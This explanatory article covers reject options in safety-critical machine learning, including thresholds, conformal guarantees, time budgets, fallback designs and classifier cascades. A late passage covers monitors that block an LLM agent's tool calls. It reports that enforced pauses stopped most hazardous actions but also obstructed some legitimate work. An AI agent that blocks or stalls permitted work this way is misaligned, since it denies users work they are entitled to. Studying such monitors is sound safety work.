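# Fallback Actions When a Learned Component Rejects an Input in a Safety-Critical System

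## What does it mean for a learned component to reject an input?

A learned component is a part of a system that engineers train on data instead of programming with explicit rules. A common kind is the classifier, which assigns an input such as a camera image to one class from a fixed list. The classes might be types of traffic sign in a car or diagnoses in a hospital. A reject option lets such a component withhold its output for an input it would probably get wrong.

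Without a reject option, a classifier assigns a class to every input. It typically computes one score per class, and a final step, the softmax, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Engineers treat these numbers as probabilities, and the classifier outputs the class with the largest. It cannot output "none of these". A classifier with the classes red, amber and green will divide its probability among the three whether the image shows a traffic light, a sunset or mud on the lens. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, defines a model with a reject option as a function m(x). This function equals the ordinary prediction h(x) when a second function, the rejector, accepts the input, and the empty symbol ∅ when the rejector does not.

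A component that can reject inputs may give a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer. Withholding an output that would have been correct is a false rejection, and letting a wrong output through is a missed rejection.

### Ambiguity and novelty

Ambiguity rejection applies when an input plausibly belongs to more than one class. For example, a speed-limit sign may be so far away that its first digit could be a 3 or an 8. More training images of the same kind would not help, because the same blurred shape can have either label. Hendrickx and colleagues also count as ambiguous the cases where the model is too simple for the true pattern, such as when it draws a straight line through a curved border between two classes.

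Novelty rejection applies when an input is unlike the training data. The cause may be a situation that nobody collected data for, a broken sensor, a gradual change in the surroundings or an input designed to mislead the classifier. *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS* (Gu and Easwaran, 2019) gives the example of a wall-following robot whose classifier uses a front and a left sensor to predict whether the robot is turning sharply right. (CPS are cyber-physical systems, which closely link software and physical processes.) The training samples covered only a small part of the possible readings. The classifier was right on almost all the training samples, but its accuracy fell to 66% on test samples, and its confidence stayed very high in regions with no training data.

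A learned component usually rejects an input when its confidence is low, which works much better for ambiguous inputs than for novel ones. A classifier's decision boundary is where two classes score equally. Where training data are dense, the boundary runs through the region where the classes overlap, so the class of an input near it is doubtful. Varshney (2016) points out in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* that where data are sparse, the boundary's position may reflect only the assumptions built into the model, in which case an input's distance from it is "fairly meaningless".

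A classifier can be very confident about an input unlike any in its training data. Suppose a classifier with a single input x gives class A the probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which puts the boundary at x = 0, and all its training inputs lay between −4 and 4. The probability of class A is 0.62 at x = 0.5, where uncertainty is appropriate, and 0.98 at x = 4. At x = 10, far outside the training data, it is 0.99995. Confidence increases with distance from the boundary, and an input unlike the training data can lie very far from the boundary.

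*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the same thing happens in ReLU networks, a widely used family whose output is a piecewise linear function of the input. Under a mild condition, scaling up almost any input far enough drives the network's confidence in some class towards 1. A reject option that uses only the network's output cannot catch such inputs. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values are bounded. However, the paper cites many reports of networks giving confident predictions for images far from their training data.

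Detecting novel inputs requires an estimate of P(X), how common such inputs were in the training data, whereas an ordinary classifier estimates P(Y|X), the probability of a label given the input. Gu and Easwaran use a decision tree to divide the input space into boxes and score each box by how densely training points fill it. The system can then reject an input from a nearly empty box, however confident the classifier is.

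As *CHASE* (2026) notes, a single confidence number also does not show by itself whether the uncertainty comes from ordinary prediction error, a mismatch with the training data or insufficient evidence. The cause matters in practice because a second photograph may make a blurred digit readable, but it will do little to help the component recognize a type of sign that was missing from the training set.

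### Chow's rule

The confidence threshold for rejecting an input depends on the loss assigned to a rejection. C. K. Chow derived this threshold in papers published in 1957 and 1970, the first of them on character recognition. Suppose a correct answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a fixed loss of c. If the highest class probability is p, answering with that class is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is also 1 − p. Answering has a lower expected loss than rejecting when 1 − p is below c, so Chow's rule is to reject when p is below 1 − c.

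With c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9. If an image's top probability is 0.95, answering has an expected loss of 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for rejecting, so the component should answer. If the top probability is 0.8, answering has an expected loss of 0.2, twice that of rejecting, so the component should reject. Choosing c = 0.1 means treating one error as equal to ten rejections. A designer who considers an error a hundred times worse than a rejection would set c = 0.01 and accept only inputs with a top probability above 0.99. With two classes, the top probability is never below 0.5, so the component never rejects if c is 0.5 or more.

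The rule is optimal only if the estimated probabilities are correct, as *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed. That paper proposed a separate threshold for each class. Dietterich's lecture slides, *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, describe a simpler fix, which is to run the classifier on new labelled examples and choose the lowest threshold at which the accepted answers reach the target accuracy. This works without correct probabilities, provided that the new examples resemble the inputs the component will receive in use. The original rule also assumes that c is the same for every input, which is seldom true for a moving vehicle.

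### Coverage and selective risk

Two quantities describe a component with a reject option. Coverage is the share of inputs it accepts. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines selective risk as the average loss on the accepted inputs, E[loss | accepted]. If every error counts as 1, selective risk is the error rate on the accepted inputs.

Suppose that a classifier labels 100 images and gets 9 wrong. Of the 60 images with a top probability of at least 0.95, 1 is wrong. Of the 20 between 0.90 and 0.95, 1 is wrong; of the 12 between 0.70 and 0.90, 3 are wrong; and of the 8 below 0.70, 4 are wrong. Raising the threshold then has these effects:

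| Threshold | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk | False rejections | Total cost at c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9 | 9.0% | 0 | 9.0 |
| 0.70 | 92% | 5 | 5.4% | 4 | 5.8 |
| 0.90 | 80% | 2 | 2.5% | 13 | 4.0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 1 | 1.7% | 32 | 5.0 |

The total loss is lowest at 0.90, the threshold given by Chow's rule. Raising the threshold to 0.95 removes one more error but rejects 20 more images, 19 of which the classifier had labelled correctly. Selective risk alone would favour 0.95 because it is measured only on accepted inputs. A component can therefore have zero selective risk while accepting only one easy image in a thousand, which is too few to be useful.

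Dietterich reports results for a handwritten digit classifier with a rejection threshold of 0.87 on the top probability. It rejected 33.4% of the test images, and 99.87% of the remaining classifications were correct.

### Where the rejector sits

Hendrickx and colleagues sort designs by how the rejector connects to the predictor. A separate rejector filters inputs before they reach the predictor and uses no information from it. Engineers can add one to an existing component without retraining it, and the reason for each rejection is easy to trace. In practice, such filters mostly handle novelty, because they compare the input with the training data and have no access to the predictor's uncertainty. One common version draws a closed surface around the training examples and rejects whatever falls outside it.

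A dependent rejector comes after the predictor and uses its output. Chow's threshold on the top probability is the simplest example. Another version runs several models on the same input and rejects when they disagree. This design suits ambiguous inputs and can be added to an existing component, but it is only as good as its confidence measure, which is the weakness seen in the wall-following robot. Both separate and dependent rejectors can serve as monitors, which sit outside the component and determine at run time whether the system may use its output.

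In an integrated design, a single model learns to predict and to reject together. Dietterich describes SelectiveNet, a neural network whose shared layers feed three outputs. The first classifies, the second signals rejection, and the third classifies every training image so that the shared layers also learn from the difficult ones. The designer sets a target coverage, and training penalises any shortfall below it. The main classifier need not learn to distinguish images that the network will reject anyway, and Dietterich concludes that joint training gives better results than a threshold added afterwards. This design requires a purpose-built training method, and changing the rejection rate may mean retraining the whole model. Since an ordinary classifier provides little information about novelty, a system that has to catch both difficult and novel inputs will usually need more than one signal.

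### What conformal and epistemic methods guarantee

Even a plain threshold can come with a guarantee about future data. Dietterich gives a theorem that if the threshold is chosen on enough fresh labelled examples, the true error rate on accepted inputs will, with high probability, exceed the target by at most a small margin. Conformal prediction gives a different guarantee, about a set of labels instead of a single answer. For each possible label, the method measures how strange the new input would look with that label, compared with earlier labelled examples. It returns the set of labels that don't look too strange. At a chosen error level ε, this set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε.

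*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a reject option for problems with two labels. The component accepts an input only if the prediction set holds exactly one label. A set with both labels leads to an ambiguity rejection, and an empty set leads to a novelty rejection. The term "novelty" fits only if the measure of strangeness reflects distance from the training data. A measure based on the classifier's own confidence would miss unfamiliar inputs on which the classifier is confident.

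The error rate on accepted inputs, those with single-label sets, is (ε − P(empty)) / P(single). This is because ε is the error rate over all inputs, and every empty set counts as an error while two-label sets never do, so the remaining errors are all in single-label sets. If ε = 0.05, 1% of sets are empty and 50% have a single label, the error rate on accepted inputs is 0.04 / 0.5, or 8%. A designer who expected 5% would be too optimistic.

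The exact result also requires the component to learn the true label after every prediction. A deployed component more often uses one fixed calibration set, which weakens the guarantee. It then holds with probability 1 − δ, and only if the designer lowers ε by √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of calibration examples. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the reduction is about 0.039, so to be 95% sure of an overall error level of 5%, the designer must run the method at about 1.1%, which produces larger sets and more rejections.

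Newer methods extend the guarantee beyond whether a prediction is right or wrong. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) covers any bounded loss and any model, and separates two targets. The first limits the loss from accepted cases averaged over all cases, and the second limits that loss averaged over accepted cases only. If a component accepts 100 of 1,000 images and gets 5 of them wrong, the first figure is 0.5% and the second is 5%. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) sets two thresholds, one for which inputs to accept and one for how many labels to return, to meet targets for both coverage and risk.

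These guarantees rest on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the calibration data and the new data is equally likely. The assumption fails, for example, when a car's calibration images all come from summer and the car then drives in snow. Bai and Jin relax the assumption for cases where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. The guarantees also hold only on average over many inputs, so they do not bound the chance of error on a particular image.

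Epistemic methods distinguish between causes of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise that no amount of data would remove, while epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data. In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) reject inputs based on epistemic uncertainty alone. They measure it by regret, the expected loss of the trained predictor minus that of an ideal predictor that knows the true distribution. They prove that, if the statistical model of the data is correct, the best policy for minimizing regret is to reject whenever regret exceeds a set rejection cost.

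The epistemic rule and Chow's rule can give different results. For example, on a foggy image, the ideal classifier might err 30% of the time and the trained one 32%. The regret is 0.02, so with a rejection cost of 0.1 the epistemic rule accepts. Chow's rule rejects, because the expected error of 0.32 is above 0.1. Rejecting is better in a safety-critical system, since an answer with a 32% chance of being wrong is dangerous even if no classifier could do better. Regret is more useful for finding inputs where more training data would help.

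Franc and Paplham tested their rule only on simulated curve-fitting. A follow-up, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026), proved that a designer who wants to limit both risk and regret should use a weighted sum of the two uncertainties. On real images, however, current methods' separate estimates of the two were too poor for combining them to help much.

All these methods determine when to withhold an answer, but not what the system does next. Chow represents the consequences of a rejection with a single number, c. Varshney expects a human operator to examine the case, and Gu and Easwaran name a conventional controller or a human operator as the backup. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues observe that a rejected prediction "may trigger different actions", with different costs. A doctor can look at a rejected scan later the same day, but a braking controller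 that runs many times a second needs a value on its next cycle, and a rejection (∅) does not provide one.

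## Why must the system still act after a rejection?

A rejection withholds a value from the rest of the system, but the process that the system controls continues. A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres every second, whether or not its classifier has labelled the last camera image. Blood sugar keeps rising or falling while an automatic insulin pump waits for a usable reading. The actuators, the parts that turn commands into physical effects, also have some setting at every moment. Brake pressure, a rudder's angle and a pump's delivery rate always have a value, even if it is zero. The brakes, rudder or pump therefore still affect the process after a rejection.

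The software between the component and the actuator determines what happens after a rejection. It may keep the last command in force or switch to one that an engineer chose for this situation. If nobody chose one, the command depends on details of the code. A variable that the programmer forgot to clear may still contain the previous command, or a conversion routine may turn the empty output into a zero, which for a brake means no braking. The system acts in all these cases, though in some of them nobody has checked whether the action is safe.

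Hazard analysts treat a missing command as a possible cause of harm. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers list every control action in a system and ask how each one could lead to a hazard. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) gives four situations to check: "The control action is not provided", the action is harmful, its timing or order is wrong, or its duration is wrong. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) uses the same categories for a neural network controller, and *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) uses them for electric aircraft that take off vertically. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) gives a medical example in which the pump of an artificial pancreas fails to release the insulin a patient needs. The patient faces the same risk whether the pump fails to release insulin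 because a motor jammed or because a classifier rejected a glucose reading.

A deliberate default is better than an accidental one, but it can still be wrong for the situation. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a research car that slows at 1 m/s², regardless of nearby objects, as soon as an essential part of its manoeuvre software fails. From 50 km/h, the car would need 96 metres and 14 seconds to stop, and it would hit an obstacle 25 metres ahead at 43 km/h. The designers reserve this response for the worst failures, and a safety operator is always in the car. When the manoeuvre software still works, it plans a deceleration that takes fixed and moving objects into account.

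### Human review and the dead man's switch

In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) class the reject option as a "safe fail" measure, one that keeps a system safe when it fails in its intended operation. Their other examples include electrical fuses and the dead man's switch on a train, which stops the train if the driver lets go. After a rejection, a human operator usually reviews the input, but they note that this suits only applications with long enough time scales. When the time scale is milliseconds, they accept only options that "stop operations in a reasonable manner", such as a dead man's switch.

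Rejecting an input is a "safe fail" for the component, but not necessarily for the system around it. When a classifier returns no label for a blurred road sign, it has not misled anyone, but the car is still approaching the sign.

*ZeloS* (2025) describes a research vehicle for automated driving with a dead man's switch in software. A main module sends regular commands to each of the vehicle's drive modules. If a drive module receives no command within a set time, it starts a safe stop on its own, regardless of why the commands stopped. A separate safety system, which a person can trigger wirelessly or with a switch on the vehicle, removes the drive torque.

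Such a switch acts when commands stop arriving, so it helps after a rejection only if the rejection stops the commands. If a classifier rejects an image and the planning software continues with the last accepted label, the software still sends commands on schedule and the timeout never expires. Designers therefore have to pass the rejection itself to downstream components as a signal.

Many driving situations develop over seconds, so the system need not switch within milliseconds, but an operator does not have time to study an image. Handing the decision to the driver does not solve this problem. Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* that the delay of a human review, added to the driver's reaction time, could itself cause an accident.

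### The time budget

Whether there is time for a second look depends on an inequality:

detection time + reprocessing time + response time ≤ time to harm

Detection time runs until the monitor rejects the output. Reprocessing time covers any further attempt to get a usable answer, such as taking another reading or running a second model. Response time is how long the fallback action needs to take effect. Detection and reprocessing together must fit within the time budget, which is the time left before the system must begin a safe response.

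A car travelling at 50 km/h (v = 13.9 m/s) that can brake at a = 7 m/s² takes v²/2a, or 13.8 metres, to stop. If an obstacle is 25 metres ahead, the car has 11.2 metres to spare, which it covers in about 0.8 seconds. Detection and reprocessing must both finish in that time, less any delay before the brakes grip. A one-second recheck would use up 13.9 metres, so the car would start braking 11.1 metres from the obstacle and hit it at about 22 km/h. The automated test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a delay of the same length built in.

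The inequality gives the same result. Without braking, the car would reach the obstacle in 25/13.9 = 1.8 seconds. Braking to a stop takes 2.0 seconds, but the car's average speed while braking is half its initial speed, so it travels only as far as it would in 1.0 second without braking. The response therefore counts as v/2a = 1.0 second, and the budget for an obstacle at distance d is d/v − v/2a, which is again 0.8 seconds. The budget shrinks quickly as speed increases. With the obstacle still at 25 metres, it is 2.4 seconds at 30 km/h. At 70 km/h it is negative, so the car could not stop in time even if it braked at once.

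ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, contains a similar inequality. The time to detect a fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be shorter than the fault-tolerant time interval (*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, 2024). The standard defines this interval as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, 2024). *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) gives the example of a braking system with an interval of 160 milliseconds, within which the car must detect a failed control unit and switch to a standby. The inequality has no separate term for reprocessing, so any time spent on a recheck must count as part of detection or reaction.

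A rejection is not necessarily a fault in the sense of ISO 26262. The camera and the network may both work as designed on a foggy image that no classifier could label. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from functions that work as intended but are inadequate for the situation. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) uses both standards and requires a driverless vehicle to hand over to its fallback and reach a safe state or minimal risk condition (a stable stopped state) within the fault-tolerant interval. Evidence that a vehicle meets this requirement must include the times at which it detected the problem, began the fallback and reached that state or condition.

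The interval starts when the problem occurs, which may be well before a monitor notices it. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*, Cheng (2023) considers a driving system that processes ten images a second and misses an object in every image until a monitor catches the error. The car keeps moving during this delay, so full braking may come too late. At 50 km/h, it travels 1.4 metres for each image in which the system misses the object.

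Some detection delays are deliberate. The robot safety system in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) detected a frozen AI processor in 2 milliseconds but took 2,010 milliseconds to detect a sensor fault. Its designers had set a threshold of 2,000 milliseconds for sensor faults so that brief noise would not trigger false alarms. The car in the braking example would travel 28 metres in that time and hit the obstacle before the fault was detected.

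The time to harm is also uncertain. Jones and colleagues note that engineers usually judge subjectively when a hazardous event begins. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as proximity, relative speed and visibility. Engineers would inject a fault in tests, measure the time until the score passes a threshold, and use the shortest time found for each hazard. A fixed worst-case time is especially useful after a rejection, because the system's estimate of the distance to an obstacle may come from the component whose output it has just rejected.

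### When waiting helps

Within the time available, waiting is worthwhile if better evidence is likely to arrive. Abasıkeleş-Turgut (2026), in *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions*, tested this in a simulation of 150 vehicles on a road grid of 2 by 2 kilometres. The vehicles radio one another about hazards such as accidents, and some deliberately send false reports. Each vehicle must decide whether a reported hazard is real before coming within 250 metres of it, where it could observe the hazard itself. If the hazard is real, the vehicle should take another route.

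The decision method, CREST, is a fixed formula and not a trained classifier, but it has a reject option. It weights each report by the sender's trust score, the sender's distance from the hazard and the report's age, then combines the reports into a margin between −1 (no hazard) and 1 (hazard). If the margin is at least 0.10 from zero, the decision is final. Otherwise the vehicle drives on and recalculates every second with the reports it has by then. Two agreeing reports with a weight of 0.05 each give a margin of 0.0975, just too small for a decision, and a third such report raises it to 0.143.

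A vehicle may reach the 250-metre boundary still unsure because its margin is too small. This happened in about 5.5% of the encounters in which a vehicle had received any report, where an encounter is one vehicle's approach to one hazard site. Abasıkeleş-Turgut compared three policies for these unsure vehicles, along with a forced rule that combined the reports in the same way but decided as soon as a report was available.

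| Rule | Missed hazards per 1,000 encounters | Unnecessary detours per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 100.1 | 94.8 |
| Wait; if still unsure, keep the route | 136.9 | 65.9 |
| Wait; if still unsure, follow the likelier answer | 96.1 | 81.0 |
| Wait; if still unsure, take the detour | 84.5 | 123.2 |

Waiting and then doing nothing missed 36.8 more hazards per 1,000 encounters than deciding at once. Only the best-guess policy reduced both missed hazards and unnecessary detours compared with the forced rule. The cautious policy missed the fewest hazards but caused the most detours. By these figures, the cautious policy is better overall than the best-guess policy only if a missed hazard is more than about 3.6 times as bad as an unnecessary detour.

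All three waiting policies make the same firm decisions, so they have the same rate of firm errors, 4.7%, compared with 7.2% for the forced rule. Judged by that rate alone, waiting would seem to improve safety under every policy, including the one that missed the most hazards. Abasıkeleş-Turgut concludes that abstention is "a waiting state with a resolution policy, not ... a third answer". Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to a rejection, but Abasıkeleş-Turgut notes that a vehicle's situation differs because it gathers more evidence as it approaches and must eventually act.

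How much waiting helps depends on how much new evidence arrives. With 300 vehicles instead of 150, only 1.8% of encounters ended unsure, and the extra hazards missed by doing nothing fell to 6.0 per 1,000. The simulation assumed perfect radio reception, and lost messages would leave more vehicles unsure. Vehicles in the simulation also had time to wait because they could safely drive on meanwhile. On average, vehicles that waited made their firm hazard decisions only about a metre closer to the hazard than vehicles under the forced rule.

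### Fail-stop and fail-operational systems

When the system can no longer wait, the simplest fallback is to switch off. Pataricza's lecture slides, *Towards using ML in critical applications*, divide systems by whether this is safe. A fail-stop system reaches a safe state by switching off, so it needs only to detect the error and stop. A fail-operational system cannot switch off safely, so it must continue to provide full service or a reduced but safe one.

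A bench saw that uses a camera to detect hands near the blade can be fail-stop. If the classifier rejects an image, the saw cuts its own power, and the worst result is usually a spoiled piece of wood. Stopping is still an action with a deadline, because the blade must stop turning before a hand can reach it.

An aircraft in flight cannot safely stop. If its software rejects an image of a possible landing site, the aircraft still needs lift and control until it lands. If a switch cut the engines after a missed message, a rejection would cause a crash. Varshney and Alemzadeh advise stopping operations in a reasonable manner when decisions must be made in milliseconds, but this advice suits a saw or a train, not an aircraft. Cars are harder to classify because stopping is safe in a parking bay but may be dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway.

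Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) use slightly different terms in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*. They call a system "fail-safe" if it stops performing its function and moves to a defined safe condition, which corresponds to Pataricza's "fail-stop". They call a system "fail-operational" only if it keeps at least its normal performance after a fault, and "fail-degraded" if it continues with less. For example, a car is fail-degraded if its engine control limits the car's speed after a fault so that the driver can still get home.

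Stolte and colleagues also leave out the common term "fail-silent", which describes a component that gives no output after a failure, because they find a system with no output at all "hard to imagine". In a system that is normally always active, sudden silence also carries information to the parts connected to it. They cite the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz for the point that a safe state is a condition of the controlled object, such as the car, and not of the computer.

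Their steer-by-wire example shows that the same silence can have different effects. Two electric motors turn the wheels, and a fault makes motor A stop producing torque. If motor B can supply all the torque the car needs, the steering is fail-operational. If motor B can supply only part of that torque, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. Without a second motor, the car could not steer at all. Motor A behaves the same way in each case, so whether its silence is safe depends on the rest of the steering system.

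The same reasoning applies to a classifier that returns ∅. In a fail-operational design, something else must then provide a usable result. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for automated vehicles. One monitor compares the outputs of several different AI perception systems by voting, and another looks for objects that may have been absent from the training data. The robot safety system with the two-second sensor threshold also has a backup computer, which keeps working during the roughly 40 seconds it takes to restart a failed one.

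### Rejections without a moving process

The claim that a system must always act is weakest when no physical process depends on its next output. Suppose a classifier sorts hospital scans overnight for a radiologist to read in the morning. If it rejects a routine scan, the scan can join the ordinary queue, and a few hours' delay does no harm. Placing the scan in the queue is still an action, but almost any place would do. Using the ordinary queue would be dangerous if the scan showed bleeding in the brain. How long a scan can safely wait depends on the patient's condition, which the rejected output was supposed to reveal, so a cautious design would move rejected scans from emergency patients to the front.

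Stopping a software agent can do harm even when no physical process is running, because the agent may have left a task half finished. These agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, for example to edit records or make payments. Suppose an agent has deleted a company's old customer records, and a monitor then blocks the import of the new ones. The company has no customer records until someone finishes or reverses the task.

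Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that methods for rejecting single predictions do not transfer directly to multi-step tasks. An irreversible early step limits later corrections, and an unverified assumption in one step carries over into the next. An agent may also not know whether its last action worked. If a payment request returns an unclear response, stopping leaves the payment's status unknown, while repeating the request might cause a second payment.

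One proposal is "informed abstention", a pause that blocks the agent's next tool call, reports what is missing and starts a specific recovery action. If the agent lacks information, it asks the user. If it cannot confirm the result of an action, it makes one limited check and then either continues or hands the task over. If it lacks authority for a major change, it explains the consequences and asks for approval. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, enforcing such pauses blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions. Usability in scenarios where the agent had authority was 75–92%, so the pauses also obstructed some legitimate work.

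Blocking the next call cannot undo the calls before it. In the customer records example, the agent should import and check the new records before it deletes the old ones, so that a rejection at any point leaves the company with a complete set.

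## How is a rejected input reprocessed, and how long does that take?

A second attempt is useful only if it uses information that the first one lacked. Most trained networks always give the same output for the same input, so rerunning the model on the same image takes time and produces the same rejection. Some networks are deliberately randomized, but the variation between their runs shows only how unsure the network is. New information can come from another sensor reading, a longer series of readings, a model with different training or a person. The delay ranges from a tenth of a second or less for another camera image to minutes for a person.

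### Another reading or a longer window

A camera that takes ten images a second provides a new one after 0.1 seconds. The new image helps if the cause of the rejection was brief, but not if the cause is still there, like mud on the lens. If reflections spoil one image in ten at random, they spoil two in a row only one time in a hundred.

The system can also act to get a better reading. Aldomà, Brando and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, suggest that a car unsure about a road sign could slow down or change the lights pointed at the sign. Slowing down also gives the system more time.

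A longer window allows several readings to be averaged. If each has independent random noise, averaging n readings divides the noise (standard deviation) by √n. Four readings halve it, but cutting it to a tenth takes 100 readings, or ten seconds at ten readings a second. Successive readings often share part of their error, which makes averaging less effective. If any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], where σ² is the variance of one reading. With ρ = 0.5, the noise stays above 71% of its original level no matter how many readings are averaged.

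### Analysing heart rhythm during chest compressions

An automated external defibrillator analyzes a patient's heart rhythm to determine whether an electric shock could correct it. Chest compressions distort the heart's electrical signal, so conventional devices prompt the rescuer to stop compressions during each analysis. Almost no blood reaches the brain during these pauses.

The LIFEPAK CR2, a defibrillator made by Stryker, has an algorithm called cprINSIGHT that can analyse the heart rhythm during chest compressions. The algorithm has three possible results: shock, no shock and no decision. After "no decision", the device prompts the rescuer to pause compressions and analyses the undistorted signal. This provides new information, but the patient receives no compressions during the pause.

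Compressions are a good fallback here because patients in cardiac arrest need them whatever their heart rhythm. If a pause for analysis lasts 10 seconds and the algorithm reaches a decision without one in 70 of every 100 cases, the average pause falls from 10 seconds to 3. A device that never required a pause would eliminate those 3 seconds too, but some patients would wait longer for a shock they needed.

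### Trying a second model

A second model that processes the same image gets no new information about the scene, but it can still help if its training covered something that the first model missed. Aldomà and colleagues built a chain of three small neural networks to classify German road signs. Before each network, a separate "meta-classifier" estimates how likely that network is to be right, and passes the image on if the estimate is below a threshold of at least 0.9. The second and third networks train only on images that the earlier stages rejected, so that each specializes in images that were difficult for the networks before it.

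On its own, the first network misclassified 37.5% of the 12,630 test images. The full chain misclassified 7.9% and rejected 28.0%. The paper's counts show how much each stage contributed:

| Network | Images received | Images it answered | Share of answers correct | Images passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12,630 | 7,358 | 90% | 5,272 |
| Second | 5,272 | 1,309 | 88% | 3,963 |
| Third | 3,963 | 430 | 67% | 3,533 |

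Each successive network classified a smaller share of the images it received, and did so less accurately. The third network classified only 11% of its images and got one in three of those wrong, so a designer with a tight time limit might do better to leave it out. Forcing it to classify every image would have been worse, because it would have correctly classified only 412 of the 3,533 images that the chain finally rejected.

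These networks were deliberately simple. A better first network would pass fewer images to the second, and those images would be harder, so the second network would not necessarily resolve a larger share of them.

### Fail-controlled classifiers

Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, describe nine designs that surround a classifier with other components in order to turn wrong answers into rejections. Three of the designs add checks to a single classifier:

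- An input processor examines the input before the classifier receives it and rejects it if it looks damaged or unfamiliar. Some versions also remove noise from an image and pass on the cleaned copy, which can avoid a rejection.
- An output processor applies a threshold to the highest class probability, as in Chow's rule. The tests used a threshold of 0.8.
- A safety wrapper can examine the input, the output and the steps in between. In the tests, it combined the other two designs and rejected an input if either check failed.

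The researchers tested these designs on three tabular datasets covering attacks on a computer network, failures in a metro system and errors in a set of software services. They left some kinds of attack, failure and error out of the training data, so 20%, 12% and 8% of the test inputs, respectively, were of unfamiliar kinds. The table gives results for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Each cell shows the share of all inputs that the system accepted but misclassified, followed by the share it rejected.

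| Design | Network attacks | Metro failures | Software errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest alone | 12.3% / 0% | 12.6% / 0% | 6.2% / 0% |
| With input processor | 2.6% / 22.2% | 0.0% / 12.6% | 1.8% / 6.6% |
| With output processor | 12.3% / 0.1% | 12.6% / 0.1% | 5.6% / 2.9% |
| With safety wrapper | 2.5% / 22.3% | 0.0% / 12.6% | 1.4% / 9.2% |

On the metro data, the input processor rejected almost exactly the inputs that the random forest would have got wrong. On the network data, both the input processor and the safety wrapper were much less precise. The wrapper rejected 223 of 1,000 inputs, of which 98 would have been errors and 125 were false rejections. A system using this wrapper would have to reprocess more than a fifth of its inputs, most of them unnecessarily.

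The output processor had almost no effect on the random forest, whose confidence was usually above 80% even when it was wrong. With logistic regression, the same threshold cut errors on the network data from 24.5% to 1.7% but rejected 62.1% of inputs. Engineers therefore have to set the threshold separately for each classifier.

Recovery blocks and voting both use several classifiers, each with its own reject option. A recovery block runs the classifiers one after another until one accepts the input, then uses that classifier's answer. Khokhar and colleagues recommend starting with classifiers that are fast and rarely wrong, even if they reject many inputs, and ending with those that reject few.

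The last classifier in the sequence strongly affects how many unfamiliar inputs are rejected. One version of the recovery blocks ended with a classifier that could still reject, and it rejected 73% of the unfamiliar inputs in the network data, 98% in the metro data and 48% in the software data. A second version rejected none, because it added a decision tree that answered every input the earlier classifiers had rejected. Reprocessing an input until some model answers can therefore remove the protection that the reject option gave.

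Trying models in sequence saves time on average but not in the worst case. Suppose three models take 10, 40 and 100 milliseconds, and the first two pass inputs to the next model at the rates in the road-sign chain. The average time is then about 58 milliseconds, but an input that goes through all three models takes 150 milliseconds. Running the three in parallel would always take 100 milliseconds, if the computer has the capacity. The time budget has to cover the worst case, which occurs with the inputs that are hardest to classify.

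Voting runs n classifiers in parallel and accepts an answer only if at least k of them agree on it. It left the fewest errors of all the designs Khokhar and colleagues tested, on both tables and images. It rejected at least 82% of the unfamiliar inputs in every tabular dataset, but only 25% and 37% in two of the three image datasets.

Both designs work best when the classifiers fail on different inputs, but they often fail on the same ones. Averaged over the three image sets, a network called DenseNet with an output processor rejected 32.7% of images, and one called Inception rejected 27.9%. If the rejections had been independent, both networks would have rejected about 9% of images. They both rejected 23%, so Inception would have rejected about 70% of the images that DenseNet rejected and passed to it. The two networks accepted wrong answers on 5.1% and 6.5% of images, and both did so on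 about 4%, compared with 0.3% if the errors had been independent.

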